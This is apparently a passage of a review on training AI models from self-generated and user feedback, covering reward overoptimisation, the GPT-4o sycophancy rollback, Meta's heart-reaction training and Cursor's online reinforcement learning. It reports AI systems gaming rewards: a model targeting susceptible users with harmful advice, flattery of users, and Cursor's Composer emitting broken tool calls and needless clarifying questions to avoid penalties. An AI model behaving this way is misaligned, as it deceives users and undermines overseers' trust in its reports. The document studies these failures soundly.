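| Source of the majority labels | Frozen original model | Model under training |

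When trained on few problems, the model soon gives consistent answers to each one, and the reward then changes it little. With a steady supply of new problems, giving the same answer to all of them becomes an easier way to raise the reward. He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they had found, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Models that gained more from training on true labels collapsed later, so the researchers propose the timing of collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training.

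Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. But frozen labels may also limit improvement. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them moved the weights much less in the right direction.

More than one research group has found this problem, and it also occurs with rewards other than majority voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in three Qwen models under majority voting. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, because every extra word lowers the product of the probabilities. Rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that confidence rewards helped early on in programming tasks but risked reinforcing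 wrong solutions later.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model's own judgement can carry new information if checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes only a short calculation.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's verdict on its own solutions as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the true success rate kept rising. Both models solved more new puzzles than models trained to be confident. A version already trained to follow instructions rose from above 60% to above 80%.

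Suppose a model solves 20% of puzzles and its checks are right 90% of the time, whether or not the solution is correct. It then accepts 18% of its solutions that are correct and 8% that are wrong, both as shares of all its solutions, so about 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. The check adds information that the model did not have when it proposed the solution, unlike in the urn example.

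If the checking errors are random and equally common for all kinds of answer, they only slow learning, like the 10% label noise in the earlier bandit table. But if the model learns to write solutions that its checker wrongly accepts, the errors bias the reward. The early fall in accuracy shows that this can happen even with simple arithmetic. Programs that run code or check formal proofs are safer checkers because training does not change them, but they provide outside labels, not self-generated rewards.

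### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a fixed reward model before true quality falls. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, without collecting new labels, and tracked the gold model's score.

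The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. When the system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the true score is roughly

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

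Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing higher learned scores always raises the expected true reward. For example, if the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, each extra point of learned score adds an average of 0.75 points of true reward. The fall requires errors with some other structure, such as large overestimates of unusual answers. The result therefore fits the proofs on misspecification better than those on random noise.

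Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. Penalising distance from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier studies often took the reward model as given, without asking how much policy change its preference data could support.

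### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model to test how far fresh comparisons reduce over-optimisation. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, so all the preference labels came from outside the agent. The team then fitted a much smaller reward model and optimised the policy against it.

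In the first round, the true score eventually fell below zero as optimisation continued. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances from the original policy, and the gap between learned and true scores was smaller. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

Three ways of handling the preference data gave different results:

- *Accumulating* all comparisons from every round gave the highest true scores.
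- *Sampling* from all rounds, while keeping the dataset the same size, did less well.
- *Replacing* the old comparisons with the latest ones did slightly worse than sampling.

By the last round, accumulation had four times as much data as replacement. Since sampling was only slightly better than replacement, most of accumulation's benefit probably came from the amount of data, not from keeping people's judgements of earlier policies. Replacement would cause a collapse in the urn, but it did not here because each new batch brought outside labels.

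The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original language model each round was the most reliable method. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then its responses had become less varied, which left less room for improvement. A language model has to be trained out of behaviour it has already learned, whereas a bandit agent can switch arms as soon as its estimates improve.

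### Approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They generated about 128,000 opening situations across four areas, including personal advice and travel bookings. They trained until approval stopped rising and used a separate language model to check the responses for harm.

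Approval and harmful behaviour rose together within a few rounds. In one experiment, only 2% of users would approve of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from the context and gave them harmful advice, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

A bandit in which the best-rated arm depends on the user would behave the same way. Suppose 2% of users prefer B and the rest prefer A, although A is better for everyone. An agent that learns both preferences perfectly will always play the worse arm for the 2%, which amounts to about 2,000 of 100,000 rounds and a true regret of 200. This regret grows linearly, but it is only 2% of the maximum, so an average over all users could easily hide it.

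The bias in these experiments is mainly fixed and differs between users, whereas the theory of influenceable feedback describes a habit that forms gradually. The researchers instructed the simulated users to react in certain ways, and most of these reactions did not change during training. In one of the four areas, however, the model's advice affected what users did, which affected their later ratings. The experiments show that training can find a small group of susceptible users, but they don't measure how common such people are.

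Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some areas but led to subtler manipulation in others. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

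*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later found that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information to other users.

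## Observations of deployed systems that learn from their own users

Nobody can calculate a deployed system's regret, because nobody knows which arm is best. A chatbot's developers can count approvals, but they can't tell from the count how many went to good answers. They can see drift in the system's behaviour, options it has stopped trying even though people want them, and disagreement between the training signal and people's later judgement. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own reports, which may leave out failures.

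### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

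OpenAI's brief explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

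A modest change in weights can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores honest answers at 0.9 and flattering ones at 0.8, while users rate them 0.80 and 0.95 on average. Honest answers have the higher total when the ratings have a weight of 35%, but flattering answers do at 45%, and further training then pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI describes user feedback as a contributing cause but not the only one, and calls this an early assessment. It published no comparison of the same model trained with and without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. The ratings fit the pattern of errors that differ between arms, and such errors can mislead an agent however much data it collects.

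OpenAI found no serious problem in its offline evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

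The live test could hardly have shown whether the model had learned to flatter users, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the model had just been trained partly on thumbs ratings. A flattering model would probably do well on such a test. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

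Meta has published figures for a similar trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would leave a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the weight on the predicted reaction but keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

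| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models trained for hearts learned to close conversations. They asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall.

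Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% gain amounts to roughly 280 more hearts per million messages. The messages without hearts provide little evidence of whether the user was satisfied.

The reward model was good at its task. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of them trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live reaction rate. But users give hearts for cheerful farewells as well as useful answers. Han and colleagues could detect the drop in helpfulness because they had a separate helpfulness score, based on expert annotators' comparisons. That score is also a learned proxy, but users' hearts did not determine it.

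Training directly on live reactions avoids a reward model's prediction errors. In one set of live tests of a deployed video recommender, watch time rose by 0.610% with direct user feedback and 0.537% with a reward model (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). But watch time is closely related to what the system was trained to increase, so these figures don't show whether people were happier with what they watched.

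### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained its models on live use several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

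0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%.

Each cycle of releasing a model and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. For the same number of requests, accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

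When the model withholds a suggestion, the user cannot accept or reject it, so the model learns nothing about it from this reward. Because its behaviour is partly random, the model still sometimes shows such suggestions, but as the probability of showing them falls, so does the chance of discovering that users would now accept them.

A follow-up, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of standard tests. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

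It also disclosed two ways in which Composer gamed the reward:

- *Broken tool calls.* Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail. An honest failure would have counted against it, whereas a broken call cost nothing. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.
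- *Needless questions.* Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

In both cases the model affected which of its attempts received a label. A bandit agent that could delete B's failures before updating its counts would soon estimate a higher success rate for B than for A, whatever their true rates.

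Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real, and that each one serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which stop users from getting their work done. It is less convincing for flattery, because users who enjoy it will approve of it rather than report a problem.

User feedback can also shape training less directly, by influencing which tasks the model practises. According to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, the company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, then builds tests and harder training tasks around those weaknesses. In one kind of task, the model has to restore a deleted feature, and its reward depends on whether the program's tests pass rather than on users' approval.

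### Thompson Sampling in live use

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released data from a more direct test of Thompson Sampling, in recommendations on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop. For seven days in November 2019, each time a user saw recommendations, the shop chose at random whether Thompson Sampling or a uniformly random rule would pick the items. In the largest of three campaigns, with 80 items, users clicked on 0.50% of the recommendations from Thompson Sampling and 0.35% of the random ones. Thompson Sampling also had the higher click rate in the other two campaigns, for men's and women's clothing.

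Over 12.2 million recommendations, the difference amounts to about 18,000 clicks. This is strong evidence that Thompson Sampling beats chance, but calculating the regret would also require the click rate of the best possible choice.

Because the recommendations were random, each day's click rate is a fair estimate of an item's appeal that day. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) uses these rates to show that the items' relative appeal shifted within the week, which violates the classical theorem's assumption of fixed success rates. Changes in the items, the audience or the products displayed alongside them could have caused the shift, and the data are not enough to tell which.

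Roblox, a gaming platform, uses Thompson Sampling to choose the thumbnail images that advertise its games. To adapt to change, the algorithm uses only the last seven days of data. This fixed window keeps the posterior from narrowing beyond a certain point, so the agent keeps exploring at a roughly constant rate and regret grows linearly, though slowly. Results also reach the algorithm hours late.

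Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested a new way of adding thumbnails there. The old system erased its data on every existing thumbnail whenever a new one arrived, and restarted them all from Beta(1, 1). The new one kept the data and gave the newcomer a prior under which its first draws would beat the current leader's with a chosen probability. Over 20 days, the platform assigned whole games at random to one of three versions:

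| Version | Play-throughs per impression | Impressions on thumbnails that did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from Beta(1, 1) | baseline | 64.1% |
| Newcomer's draw wins 3% of the time | +0.20% | 52.1% |
| Newcomer's draw wins 10% of the time | +0.19% | 50.6% |

The last column is about as close as a live system gets to measuring regret. Zhao and Zhao calculated its values afterwards by treating the thumbnail the algorithm settled on as the best one, so they would miss any case where it settled on the wrong thumbnail. All three versions use Thompson Sampling, so the experiment compares only different ways of setting it up. It also can't separate the benefit of the new prior from the benefit of keeping old data.

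About half the impressions still went to losing thumbnails. In the running example, the corresponding share over 100,000 rounds is about 0.3%. New arrivals, delays and forgotten data keep a live system close to the high-regret early phase of learning, where the logarithmic formula predicts regret poorly.

Simulations based on field data can report regret because the researchers set the true rates themselves. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) sets them using open rates from a real marketing campaign, for 30 AI-refined options and 10 written by people. Over 100,000 rounds, Thompson Sampling had 66% less regret than always using the best human option. It was barely better than equal allocation at identifying the best option overall, but it had less regret while searching.

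Some deployed systems use models from bandit research but leave out exploration. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that uses early listening data to predict long-term habits. It did well in a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users and went into production, but the tested version did not deliberately explore, because exploration was not a priority for the team running the test.

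### Content that a recommender stops showing

Like the greedy bandit agent, a recommender that doesn't explore can underrate a type of video and then rarely show it, so it gets few reactions that could correct the estimate. This is hard to observe from outside because there is no record of how users would have reacted to videos they weren't shown.

An experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform revealed such a case by accident. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing by promoting short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users randomly assigned to the promotion with 100,000 who were not. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system ranked the clips higher for each user in the promotion group until one had appeared.

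Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the promotion ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. The share of recommended videos about games had also risen by almost 4% in relative terms, and the share about books had fallen by more than 2%. Types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

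Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it updated its estimates in response to their reactions to the clips. The random assignment shows that the promotion caused the rise in use. The standard errors do not seem to account for the similarity in a user's behavior from day to day, but the first-week effects would remain clear even after the largest possible correction.

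The mechanism is less certain, since the researchers inferred it from the contents of the feeds. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. The system may have found better matches, or the videos may have changed what people wanted. More viewing at 3 a.m. also doesn't mean that users were better off, and the campaign was based on the belief that they weren't.

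Showing more unfamiliar content is not always the right response. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), which draws on work at the shopping site Taobao, recommends first checking how well the ranking model's predictions match people's reactions to content it has little data on. The check takes little effort and indicates which remedy is needed.

### What a randomised holdout can detect

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps away from a change, or from the system's usual choices, to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier example of habit, people who have mostly seen B answers approve of them 95% of the time, and people with no exposure approve 80% of the time. The main group's data alone would show only that B was popular, but with 200 ratings of B from each group, the difference between them would be more than four standard errors.

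A holdout reduces the reward a system earns while it runs. At ZOZOTOWN, a random rule made about a tenth of the recommendations, and the shop gave up roughly 2,000 clicks in its largest campaign to get a week of unbiased data.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and the experts agreed that such short experiments rarely get the direction of an effect wrong. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

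The exceptions include changes to the quality of content, which is where feedback from users is most likely to mislead:

- Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years it was less active than other users.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or sensational. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout.

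An agent rewarded for activity over a few weeks would have learned to show clickbait in both cases. Longer tests are better, but they also measure activity rather than benefit to the user. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that companies usually stop a test early if its first results are very good or very bad, so the tests that run long are not a fair sample.

Data can also leak between the groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the distortion that arises when two algorithms in a live test learn from each other's results. Suppose half of users get Thompson Sampling, half get a greedy agent, and both agents train on all the data. Alone, the greedy agent might settle on B and never try A. In the test, it trains on A's successes in the other group and switches to A without exploring. Exploration would then look wasteful,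 and a company that dropped Thompson Sampling as a result would lose the data that led the greedy agent to A.

Shared data can also hide improvements. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that a new model tested on a small share of users learns mostly from data that the old model shaped. At Roblox, a redesigned thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards. They give no figures, and other changes after the launch may have contributed. Their most thorough remedy is to train each version only on data from its own group and give the groups equal traffic, which they acknowledge can be too expensive at scale.

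Even a clean holdout cannot reveal a bias that users in both groups share. If they all overlook the same faults in flattering answers, B's approval is 92% in each group, so comparing the groups does not expose the error. Finding it requires people who judge by a different standard, such as the expert testers who had doubts about GPT-4o before its release.
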